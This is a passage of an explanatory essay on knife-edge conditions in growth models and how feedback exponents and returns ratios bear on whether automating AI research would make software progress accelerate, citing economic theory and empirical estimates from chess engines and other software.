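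He illustrates this by changing how a quantity is measured. If A follows a double exponential, its logarithm grows exponentially. If A follows a logistic curve, the ratio of A to its distance below the ceiling grows exponentially. A similar formula converts regular growth to exponential growth. Each pattern therefore depends on a condition as exact as the one for exponential growth.

Growiec also explains why more general growth patterns are still special cases. Exponential growth requires a constant growth rate. Regular growth lets the growth rate fall, but its percentage rate of decline must be proportional to the growth rate itself. In a wider family of models, that rate of decline is proportional to the growth rate raised to some power, and regular growth is the case where the power is one. If the power is lower, A levels off at a finite value. If it is higher, A keeps growing without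 limit. The slowing paths that Groth and his co-authors described therefore also lie on a boundary within this wider family.

In the printed proof, Growiec takes a model that produces the pattern and adds a small constant to its equation, so that the original path no longer satisfies it. This does not always break the pattern. If A grows along a straight line, adding a constant changes the slope but the line stays straight, and bending it would require a small term that varies with A. Even when the constant breaks the pattern, the effect can be small. If dA/dt = k·A becomes k·A plus a constant, the growth rate is no longer exactly k, but it converges to k as A rises.

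Bugajewski and Maćkowiak (2015), in *On knife-edge conditions with unbounded growth*, judged the existing results unclear and incorrect, and set out to give the theory consistent foundations. They found that a knife-edge condition is present whenever the desired pattern requires or implies that some quantity grows without limit. Their result covers exponential, regular and double exponential growth, but not logistic growth, which has a ceiling.

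### How a small term can change the outcome

Growiec proved another result in 2010 that bears more directly on acceleration and slowdown. To any model in which some quantity grows without limit but never reaches infinity at a finite date, one can add a term with an arbitrarily small coefficient that changes this behavior. The quantity then reaches infinity at a finite date if the coefficient is positive, and stays below a ceiling if it is negative.

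Suppose that A starts at 1 and that dA/dt = A, so it grows at a rate of 1 per year. Two other versions add or subtract A² divided by a billion on the right-hand side. After ten years A is about 22,000 in all three versions, and the differences are around 0.002 per cent. After twenty years A is 327 million with the term subtracted, 485 million without it and 942 million with it added. About nine months later the version with the added term reaches infinity, while the version with the subtracted term is halfway to its ceiling of one billion.

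The added term grows with the square of A, so however small its coefficient, it eventually exceeds the rest of the equation. A small change in p also matters eventually, because the gap between A and A^1.000001 grows without limit. In both cases, a difference too small to notice at present levels of A determines what happens at very high levels.

This weakens the contrast between steady growth and its alternatives. Steady growth is the only fragile outcome within the family dA/dt = k·A^p. If the family also includes terms in A², growth that slows but has no limit becomes fragile too, since a tiny negative term puts a ceiling on it. A singularity also becomes fragile, because if p is 1.2, for example, subtracting a small multiple of A² prevents it, as A² eventually outgrows A^1.2. Growth that levels off is more robust, since a small enough extra term only moves the ceiling slightly.

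So if fragility were a reason to disbelieve a model, it would count against endless acceleration and endless slow growth as well as steady growth, and would favour a ceiling. But the theorem does not give the height of the ceiling. If the negative coefficient were close enough to zero, A could double any number of times before the ceiling had a noticeable effect, and it could accelerate, slow down or grow steadily on the way.

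Still, step 3 of the argument predicts only that the growth rate will rise or fall, not that A will follow an exact curve, so Growiec's result about exact patterns does not affect this prediction. His result about added terms does show that the prediction depends on the family of equations one starts from, and that it may hold only until some neglected term dominates.

### What the theorems leave open

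The theorems describe the models near a given model in a space of possible models. They do not show how probable any of these models is, or that the nearby ones are physically possible. For example, if an additional factory with the same machines and workers always produces exactly as much as the first, then doubling every input exactly doubles output, and a nearby equation with an exponent of 1.01 describes a world that does not exist. Growiec himself asks whether the changes his theorems describe might never occur in the actual world, and whether any test could establish this when economists are unsure which model is right.

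He offers three interpretations of his results without choosing between them.

Temple argues that only limited periods matter. Growiec points out that the theorems cannot be used to predict whether a departure will become visible in 5 years or in 555, and that adding a high enough power of A can make the explosion happen as soon as one likes.

Growiec also argues that knife-edge conditions are a poor reason to criticize a model, since every model of an exact pattern has them. When one model contains another as a special case, economists could instead prefer the less restrictive one. Many models do not contain one another, and Growiec suggests comparing these with statistical tests on actual data.

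The third interpretation is that economists should not design models to reproduce a pattern. They could instead measure how individual people and firms behave and add up the results, which might or might not produce steady growth. For the capital and ideas model, they would estimate all four exponents separately and check whether these give a loop gain of one. Economists who want steady growth have usually assumed the strength of feedback it requires. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, writes that existing theories typically need a knife-edge degree of externality, meaning a benefit that one person's or firm's activity brings to others, and that observations of individuals and firms have not yet confirmed this degree.

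## The feedback exponent when AI does AI research

Economists saw steady growth in the data and asked what a model needs in order to produce it, whereas writers on AI started with a machine that improves itself and asked what kind of growth would follow. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. He expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion". Ord notes that the argument implicitly assumes that the process repeats, with each machine building a successor that is even better at building successors.

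The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a toy model in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed in two years, and AI systems running on them then take over the research behind the next doubling. Researchers who think twice as fast need half the time, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years. A doubling time that halves with each doubling corresponds to a feedback exponent p of two.

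### The claim that a closed loop fizzles or explodes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, used the loop to argue against steady growth. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) argued that a process which is good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" (slang for extremely rapid self-improvement) when applied to itself. His follow-up post, *Hard Takeoff* (2008), predicted that the loop would either "peter out rapidly as improvements fail to yield further improvements" or explode. He thought a softer takeoff was possible but would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

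Yudkowsky expected a break with the past because earlier progress had a roughly constant source. Evolution improved brains without becoming much better at evolving them, and human brains improved technology while their basic design stayed the same. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, came from research by people whose brains were not doubling in speed. He thought it would be odd if the curve kept its shape once the improving computers did the research.

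In the comments below the post, he described the keyhole differently, as the range of speeds that people would find normal. Most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for human life, and he likewise expected AI progress to be either too slow to notice or too fast to follow. But speed depends on the growth constant k as well as on p, and a reader objected that k can take any value and that no line separates fast growth from slow. If p is not exactly one, the growth rate will change over time, but it could still stay within the range that people find normal for decades.

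Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could call the middle outcome unlikely when he had also said that nobody could predict the path of a takeoff mathematically. He replied that astronomers can estimate the size of the region an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing exactly where the asteroid will go. The comparison works only if we know roughly how the possible paths are distributed, and Yudkowsky did not describe that distribution for self-improving AI in his post.

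A toy model from a 2018 online discussion of AI risk assumes that the speed of research equals the intelligence of the AI doing it, and that intelligence depends on accumulated research, R. If intelligence is proportional to R, intelligence and R both grow exponentially. If it is proportional to R raised to any power below one, both grow only as a power of time. The conclusion drawn from the model was that an explosion requires AI research to be one of the rare tasks without diminishing returns, which seemed unlikely.

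A commenter replied that few people who worry about AI expect exponential growth, because it occurs only under exact conditions, and that many expect something faster. The commenter also disagreed that proportional returns are the most favourable case. If each clever trick makes a system 10 per cent more efficient instead of adding a fixed amount, intelligence rises exponentially with R, and the model reaches infinity at a finite date. The author and the commenter agreed that steady growth was a special case but disagreed about whether AI research would produce slower or faster growth.

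### The equation with AI as the researcher

To settle that disagreement, a model has to separate the difficulty of finding new ideas from the extra research labour that better AI provides. Most recent work takes Jones's equation for this purpose and writes it as

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is research labour and λ is research returns, as before. The fishing-out parameter β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as A grows, and equals one minus Jones's φ. When β is zero, a fixed research staff produces steady exponential growth. When β is one, the staff adds the same amount to A each year, and when β is above one, it adds less each year.

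A now stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power, or compute. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest form of the loop. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms.

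Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's compute could support the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. These companies now employ thousands. They add that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply this AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

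If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is compute multiplied by efficiency:

L = C·A

Doubling the number of chips doubles the number of AI researchers, and so does software that needs half as many chips for each of them. Substituting C·A for L gives

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, everything in front of A is constant, so this is the equation dA/dt = k·A^p with k = δ·C^λ and

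p = 1 + λ − β

The 1 − β part is the direct effect of existing software on the search for better software. The λ comes from the extra researchers that better software makes available. Holding compute fixed isolates the effect of software alone, and growth in compute would add to that effect.

Automating research adds λ to the feedback exponent because each improvement then also enlarges the research workforce. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent is only 1 − β, which is below one whenever ideas get harder to find. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5 in both cases. With a fixed human staff, the exponent is 0.5 and the growth rate falls towards zero. With AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, the exponent is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

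Solomonoff's model fits this formula. He assumed that constant research effort would keep doubling computer speeds at equal intervals, so β is zero and, with λ at one, p is two. According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec later found that a singularity would still occur if computer speeds would otherwise grow with the square of time, but not if they would otherwise grow linearly. Quadratic growth with a fixed staff corresponds to β = 0.5 and p = 1.5. Linear growth corresponds to β = 1 and p = 1, the knife-edge case.

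When λ is one, a self-improving system grows faster than exponentially if a fixed human staff could have made it improve faster than linearly. This is a much weaker requirement than exponential progress from a fixed staff.

Yudkowsky's point about Moore's law also depends on β. As Ord notes, the industry has needed ever more researchers to maintain the pace, so β is above zero and the exponent after automation could be above or below one. If a constant number of engineers had maintained that pace, β would be zero and handing the research to the computers would certainly cause acceleration.

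### What the ratio r measures

Since p = 1 + λ − β, p is above one exactly when λ is greater than β. Many writers on AI divide one by the other and work with the returns ratio

r = λ/β

so that p is above one when r is above one. The ratio is central to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which argues that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research.

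The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Suppose the number of human researchers grows by 10 per cent a year for a long time. By Jones's formula for long-run growth, software efficiency then grows by r times 10 per cent a year, so it doubles r times in the time the number of researchers takes to double. In Jones's example, where doubling the research share eventually made knowledge four times as high, r is two.

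When the software does the research, each doubling of its efficiency also doubles the research workforce. If r is 1.2, doubling the workforce eventually multiplies efficiency by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, which is more than enough to double the workforce again. If r is 0.8, it multiplies efficiency by only about 1.7, and the next doubling takes longer than the last. If r is 1, each doubling leads to another in the same amount of time.

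This also gives a way to look for the threshold before automation happens. As Epoch AI explains, if algorithm quality has grown faster than research inputs, the usual model predicts an explosion once better algorithms multiply those inputs. For example, if a research staff that grew by 20 per cent a year had produced software gains of 24 per cent a year, r would be 1.2. The inference holds only if both growth rates have been steady for long enough and AI researchers face the same λ and β as the people they replace.

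The ratio r and the exponent p are related by p − 1 = β·(r − 1), so they are always on the same side of one, but they are different quantities.

| λ | β | Exponent with a fixed human staff | Exponent p with full automation | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

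Two of these rows have a ratio of 1.2, but if growth starts at 1 per year, the singularity is ten years away when β is 0.5 and twenty when β is 0.25. The ratio therefore determines whether growth accelerates, but forecasting when the singularity arrives also requires β and the initial growth rate.

The symbol r can be confusing because it has two meanings. It is the exponent, 1 + λ − β, in Ord's paper, but the ratio λ/β in Eth and Davidson's work and in most of the research on measuring it. A reader who mistook a ratio of 1.2 for an exponent of 1.2 would put the singularity at year five in both of these examples.

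### Several loops at once

AI could improve more than software. Forethought distinguishes a software loop from a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more of them. The software loop is the fastest, because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually depends on factories and data centres that take years to build.

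All three loops increase the same pool of AI research labour, which is the number of chips times the computing power per chip times software efficiency. Forethought combines the loops by adding their values of r, and progress accelerates if the total is above one.

Suppose research labour grows by 1 per cent a year and r is 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chip technology. Software efficiency then grows by 0.7 per cent a year and the power of each chip by 0.6 per cent. Research labour depends on the product of the two, so together they supply 1.3 per cent growth in labour, more than the 1 per cent that produced it. Either loop alone would supply less than 1 per cent, so growth would slow. The values of r add because both improvements increase the same workforce directly. In Aghion and colleagues' model of capital and ideas, the loop gain is the product of the two effects because each quantity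 acts through the other.

The chip production loop starts close to the threshold, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which makes r equal to one. Forethought argues that r is probably higher, since robots would also improve robot technology, although raw materials that become harder to extract would lower it. It notes that Davidson made the same argument about the whole economy in a 2021 report on explosive growth, as did Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in 2023. While people do the work, a country can double its machines but not its workers, so each new machine adds less than the last. Once machines also do the workers' jobs, the country can double all its inputs, and output more than doubles if technology also improves.

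Davidson and colleagues combined these effects in a model of the whole economy with several research sectors. Their model has a technological loop, in which advances in one sector make research in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth can explode if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if neither would alone.

Adding the economic loop to the software equation can turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. Suppose r is 0.8, so that growth from software alone would slow down. Suppose also that better software raises output and companies spend some of the gain on chips, so that each 1 per cent rise in efficiency eventually brings 0.3 per cent more compute. Research labour then rises by 1.3 per cent. Multiplying this by r gives a further efficiency gain of 1.04 per cent, which is larger than the initial 1 per cent,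 so growth accelerates.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says that economy-wide growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. Without automation, diminishing returns to capital prevent this.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors automated, their model reached a singularity within six years. The date depends on the calibration, but the result shows that, in their model, a strong software feedback loop can lead to an explosion with fairly little automation elsewhere.

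Feedback loops can also run between companies. Laboratories watch their competitors, reuse one another's software and hire from the same pool of researchers, so an advance at one can speed up research at another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes these links with a matrix whose entries measure how much an improvement at one laboratory contributes to further improvement at each laboratory, after allowing for whatever slows improvement there. A small advance grows as it spreads through the network if the matrix's spectral radius, its largest long-run multiplication factor, is above one.

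Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 units at the other. An isolated laboratory's advances would die out, since 0.7 is below one. But if both improve by one unit, each then gains 1.1 units, and the improvement grows with every round. A company that measured only the feedback within its own laboratory would find 0.7 and conclude that it was below the threshold. The result applies to small departures from the current path, so it shows when acceleration can start but not how far it will go.

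### Efficiency and capability

All the versions with L = C·A assume that a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency adds 1 per cent to research labour. Cunningham and colleagues relax this assumption by multiplying r by two numbers. One is the percentage rise in AI capabilities from a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency, and the other is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1 per cent rise in capabilities. Software progress accelerates by itself if the product of all three is above one. If capabilities keep pace with efficiency but each 1 per cent gain in capabilities adds only half a per cent to research effort, r must be above two for progress to accelerate by itself.

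Researchers disagree about whether L = C·A makes an explosion look too easy or too hard. Ord points out that the model describes a growing supply of labour but leaves out growing intelligence. AI systems could also do research on making themselves more intelligent, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the model treats a large enough group of weak researchers as equal to a strong one. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same objection applies to running many copies of an AI system that cannot do the hardest parts of the work.

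Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into tasks. Efficiency is the amount of work that a unit of compute can do on the tasks AI is able to perform. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform at all. These definitions differ from everyday usage, because writing better code for the same cost counts as efficiency if the system could already write code. The number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed, and three parameters determine how research responds to the level of AI technology, A:

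- η is the percentage by which efficiency rises when A rises by 1 per cent.
- μ is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks when A rises by 1 per cent.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It lies between zero and one, so a large amount of work on one task cannot fully make up for a lack of work on another.

Software progress accelerates without limit if and only if both of these conditions hold:

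- for efficiency, λη > β
- for capability, λμ > (1−σ)β

Dividing each left-hand side by its right-hand side turns the conditions into two versions of r, an efficiency return of λη/β and a capability return of λμ/[(1−σ)β]. Both have to be above one. In the long run the feedback exponent is

p = 1 − β + λ·min(η, μ/(1−σ))

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The slower kind of progress sets the pace, and faster progress of the other kind cannot make up for it.

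If efficiency improves quickly but capability does not, the tasks that only people can do limit research output. Suppose AI can perform 90 per cent of research tasks and σ is one half. All the human researchers can move to the remaining 10 per cent, which gives each of those tasks ten times as much human work as before. Even with unlimited AI work on the other tasks, research output can then rise to at most 100 times what the people could produce alone. Output can exceed this limit only if AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve slowly come to make up most of the total cost.

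Capability gains without efficiency gains also fail, because learning a new task does not add any compute. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to do the work of another 9,000. As AI learns to perform more tasks, the company can use its compute more flexibly, and research output rises, but it can never exceed the work of 10,000 researchers. The company reaches this limit when AI can perform 90 per cent of the tasks. After that, teaching AI the remaining tasks only spreads the same compute more thinly, and people have to return to some tasks that AI can already do.

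Once the research workforce stops growing, the exponent returns to 1 − β, the value for a fixed human staff, so capability gains alone cannot sustain acceleration. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth in Jones's model because only efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers when compute is fixed.

The next table applies the formula with λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and σ at 0.5.

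| Efficiency, η | Capability, μ | Feedback exponent p | Growth rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.74 | falls towards zero |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.62 | falls towards zero |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | infinite at a finite date |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | infinite at a finite date |

When η is 1 and μ is at least 0.6, p is 1.1, the same as in the simple model with full automation. Doubling μ from 0.6 to 1.2 doesn't change p, because efficiency is then the slower of the two.

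In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Growth can still explode if that share shrinks fast enough. Eth and Davidson study what happens after full automation, whereas Tadepalli's conditions depend on how fast automation is proceeding, which researchers can try to measure now.

Steady growth still needs an exact condition, since it occurs only when the smaller of the two returns equals one.

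## How close to one is close enough, and what has been measured

Over the limited periods that Temple wanted economists to study, growth can look steady even if p is only close to one. The growth equation shows how close p has to be. This depends on how many times A doubles during the period, so the requirement is very different for an economy that doubles every few decades and for software that doubles every few months.

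### The width of the edge

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p−1), so n doublings multiply it by 2^(n(p−1)). The growth rate therefore stays within a factor of two of its starting value if p is within 1/n of one. For ten doublings, p must be between 0.9 and 1.1. To keep the growth rate within 10 per cent of its starting value over the same ten doublings, p must be within about 0.014 of one.

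The table gives both ranges and the time the doublings take at two speeds. The first speed is 2 per cent a year, roughly the long-run growth of American income per person. The second is one doubling every 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues cite as the recent pace at which better software has raised training efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency halves the compute needed to train an AI system of a given ability.

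| Doublings of A | p for growth within a factor of two | p for growth within 10 per cent | Time at 2 per cent a year | Time at 4.5 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.966 to 1.034 | 140 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.986 to 1.014 | 350 years | 4 years |
| 30 | 0.967 to 1.033 | 0.995 to 1.005 | 1,000 years | 11 years |
| 100 | 0.99 to 1.01 | 0.9986 to 1.0014 | 3,500 years | 38 years |

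An exponent of 1.1 would therefore be close enough to one for an economy over several human lifetimes, but not for AI software over a decade. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is more than nine doublings in training speed.

When p is above one, the time until the singularity can also be measured in doubling times. At its initial growth rate, g0, A takes about 0.69/g0 to double, so the singularity comes after about 1.44/(p−1) initial doubling times. At p = 1.1, that is 14.4 doubling times. The growth rate doubles in the first half of that time, so half the time may already have passed even if the growth rate has changed by no more than a factor of two. At p = 0.9, the growth rate takes the same 14.4 doubling times to halve.

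### American income and productivity

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for well over a century. That is only about four doublings, so any exponent between 0.75 and 1.25 would have kept the growth rate within a factor of two. At 1.25, a growth rate that began at 2 per cent would reach 4 per cent after a hundred years and become infinite after two hundred. American growth was steadier than this. If its trend stayed between 1.8 and 2.2 per cent, the exponent was between about 0.97 and 1.03. These ranges assume that growth came only from the feedback of income on itself, but Jones attributed most of it to rising education and a growing share of workers in research.

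Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity has grown by a constant amount each year rather than exponentially. He studies total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for. If its American level in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. This was growth of 2.45 per cent at first, but only half that rate once productivity had doubled, about forty years later. In the growth equation, a constant yearly increase means that p is zero.

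Even then, income does not grow in a straight line, because higher productivity also leads firms to use more capital per worker. In Philippon's model, output per hour eventually becomes proportional to productivity raised to the power 1/(1−α), where α is capital's share of income. The feedback exponent for output per hour is then α, or about 0.3 with the share he uses.

Philippon fitted the two models to productivity data from 1947 to 1983, where they did about equally well, and used them to predict productivity from 1984 to 2019. The linear model's predictions were close, while the exponential model's were far too high. He also made rolling ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. The linear model did better in every country, and the exponential model's errors were 30 to 60 per cent larger.

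Philippon (2023), in a revised version of *Additive Growth*, checked whether chance could explain the American result. He simulated 5,000 histories of exponential growth with random shocks. The linear model outperformed the exponential model by as much as it does in the real data in only about 2 per cent of the histories, and in 4 per cent of those where growth happened to slow down.

These tests favour a straight line over an exponential, but they do not rule out a curve in between. In Philippon's example, with growth of 2 per cent a year and measurement errors of about 1 per cent, the linear and exponential forecasts differ by two standard errors after ten years. By the same calculation, it would take about 32 years of data to distinguish p = 0.9 from p = 1, and about a century for p = 0.99. Philippon notes that his example is too optimistic, since in practice economists also have to estimate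 the trend, and the trend can change.

The linear model also needs occasional changes in the size of the yearly increase. Philippon finds one in the late 1600s, one in the early 1800s and one around 1930, after American industry had adopted electricity on a large scale. Without these changes, the model could not produce a century of steady income growth. At p = 0.3, four doublings would reduce the growth rate to about a seventh of its starting value.

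The value of p therefore depends heavily on whether these breaks count as part of the feedback. If earlier knowledge helped bring about electrification, the jump around 1930 was one way knowledge affects its own growth, and an exponent measured only between breaks leaves this effect out.

Philippon thinks earlier knowledge has a weaker effect than exponential growth implies. If the productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, American output per hour today would be about twice as high under exponential growth and about 15 per cent higher under linear growth. He finds the doubling implausible. The example shows how large an effect past discoveries must have if the exponent is one, though rejecting the doubling is a matter of intuition.

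He also argues that exponential growth requires discoveries that improve the tools that produced them. A microscope may help researchers find new drugs, but the drugs do not help anyone build a better microscope. In services, he finds such a loop almost impossible to imagine "short of a true AI revolution".

### Replies to Philippon

One online reply compared how probable the linear and exponential models make the American data since 1954. At first, it found the data about 50 times more probable under the linear model. However, the shocks to productivity, measured in percentages, have become smaller over time. The usual exponential model doesn't predict this, but a linear model with constant shocks does, because the same absolute shock is a smaller percentage of a higher level. When the reply let the shocks shrink in both models, the factor fell from 50 to about 1.6, which is enough to raise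 someone's confidence in the linear model from 50 to 61 per cent.

Philippon treats the shrinking shocks as evidence for the linear model, which needs no separate explanation for them. But the feedback exponent describes the trend, and the reply shows that most of the linear model's statistical advantage came from the size of the fluctuations around that trend.

The same reply questioned the longer history. With three breaks, the linear model has eleven adjustable numbers, so a fair comparison has to give the exponential model breaks too. With breaks at the same dates, the exponential model fitted British data better by a factor of thousands, although the reply warned that a factor this large could come from the computer failing to find the best fit. Philippon's 2023 version includes a more elaborate Bayesian comparison, which puts the probability of the linear model close to 1 for the United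 States, even when it starts in 1890 with a strong presumption in favour of exponential growth.

According to The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology and industry, growth has been faster than exponential over the very long run and slower than exponential in recent decades, and no known model explains both. A single value of p cannot explain both, because it would have to be above one for the long run and below one for recent decades.

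Philippon's results are also weaker evidence about research than they seem. He concludes that Jones's φ, the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries, is zero. This would follow if the amount of research had stayed constant. But *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that American research input grew by about 5 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014. If more research produces more ideas, productivity could have risen by the same amount each year only if discoveries were becoming harder to make, which would put φ below zero.

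Erdil and his co-authors fitted Jones's equation to the American data and could not reject the possibility that research input had no effect on productivity. Research input and productivity both rose so smoothly that 67 years of data contained about as much information as three independent observations. If research does have an effect, the returns ratio r is about 0.25, but the data cannot separate research returns, λ, from the fishing-out parameter, β.

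### Estimates from software

This is a problem for forecasts of AI progress, because how far p is from one depends on β as well as r: p − 1 = β·(r − 1).

Erdil and colleagues had their best data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They used its ratings to work out how much faster a computer would have to run to match the gains from better software. They measured research input by counting the tests that developers ran each day on the project's main testing platform. The data cover 2013 to 2024 and include a jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network to evaluate positions.

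The best fit has λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives r = 0.83 and p = 0.92. Even if these figures are exactly right, software efficiency could double twelve times before its growth rate halved. The standard error of r is 0.15, so r = 1 is only slightly more than one standard error above the estimate, and the data do not rule out acceleration.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of input is a shortcut for estimating r, but it requires long, steady growth in both. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so the shortcut would give an r of about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

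For four other kinds of software, Erdil and his co-authors had only one average rate of progress each:

- In computer vision, efficiency doubled every 9 months.
- In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the amount of experience needed halved every 11 months.
- For SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, efficiency doubled every two years.
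- In linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, it doubled a little more than every six years.

They measured research input by the number of people publishing on each subject and combined these figures with a broad prior, an initial assumption about which values are likely. The next table shows their results converted to p. The intervals cover 90 per cent of the probability, and the one for Stockfish is calculated from its standard error.

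| Software | Returns ratio r | Central β | Exponent p at that β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 (0.58 to 1.07) | 0.48 | 0.92 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Computer vision | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 0.99 | 1.43 (0.82 to 2.40) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.02 | 1.60 (0.45 to 3.73) |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 0.65 | 2.65 (1.18 to 4.82) |
| Linear programming | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.29 | 1.10 (0.03 to 3.70) |

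The interval for p excludes one only for SAT solvers. All the intervals for p are too narrow, because they were calculated with β fixed at its central value, and β is very uncertain. For computer vision, the interval for β runs from 0.22 to 4.05. The prior for β was centred on one, and with so little data the estimate has hardly moved. For linear programming, it is unclear even whether p is above or below one, because the central values of r and β give 1.10, but those of λ and β give 0.97.

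These intervals also depend on the equation being right and on the number of authors being a good measure of research. Both assumptions are hard to test with only one rate of progress per field. Erdil and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. They note that in a young field, a narrow count of researchers can grow much faster than a broad one, which would lower the estimate of r.

### From software to AI research

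Researchers have adjusted these figures further to make forecasts for AI. According to Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden raised the estimate because AI systems can gain new abilities as well as do the same things more efficiently, and lowered it because compute for experiments is limited. Their central value for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. After allowing for the shortage of compute, Eth and Davidson consider 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range.

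All of these ranges include 1. Eth and Davidson's range corresponds to a p between 0.75 and 1.5 if β is 0.5, and between 0.5 and 2 if β is 1. Forethought estimates about a 50 per cent chance that the software loop alone would accelerate.

Forethought is more confident about chip technology. It starts with an r of about 5 for all the inputs to hardware research, then lowers this to 3 because people's mental work is only part of those inputs. It doubles the result to 6 because better chips also make more capable AI systems possible, and reduces it to 4 because the easiest improvements are running out. An r of 4 puts p above one for any positive β. But the doubling and the final reduction are judgements, and Forethought gives only a 65 per cent chance that this loop would accelerate by itself.

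Chan and his co-authors estimate a date for the acceleration. They start from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39 and p is 1.39.

Each doubling of software quality would then raise the growth rate by about 31 per cent, so the rate would be ten times as high after 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, growth would reach that rate after about 17 months, and progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. On the same figures the singularity comes at 19 months, so the equation would have to fail within about two months of growth becoming ten times faster.

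The forecast depends on λ and β separately, which the data determine least well. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers immediately multiplies the flow of improvements by 2.6. Jones expected λ to be below one if researchers duplicate one another's work, and Erdil and colleagues cite a survey of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort. The next table lowers λ while keeping r at 1.39 (1.40/1.01) and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

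| λ | β | Exponent p | Doublings until growth is ten times faster | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 12 | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.14 | 24 | 44 months |

As long as r stays above one, a lower λ delays the tenfold rise but does not prevent it. It is still uncertain whether r is above one. Its 90 per cent intervals in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the third lies entirely above one.

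Chan and his co-authors explain why the true value could be lower than these estimates. AI companies expanded their compute rapidly during the years that the data cover, and some software improvements work much better with more compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. An estimate of r that credits all of this progress to researchers is therefore too high for a loop with fixed compute. Limited data also suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

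Other omissions bias the results in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out gains made after the main training run and treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. Chan and his co-authors also warn that they apply Jones's equation to growth far faster than the few per cent a year against which economists have checked it.

### The strength of the loop today

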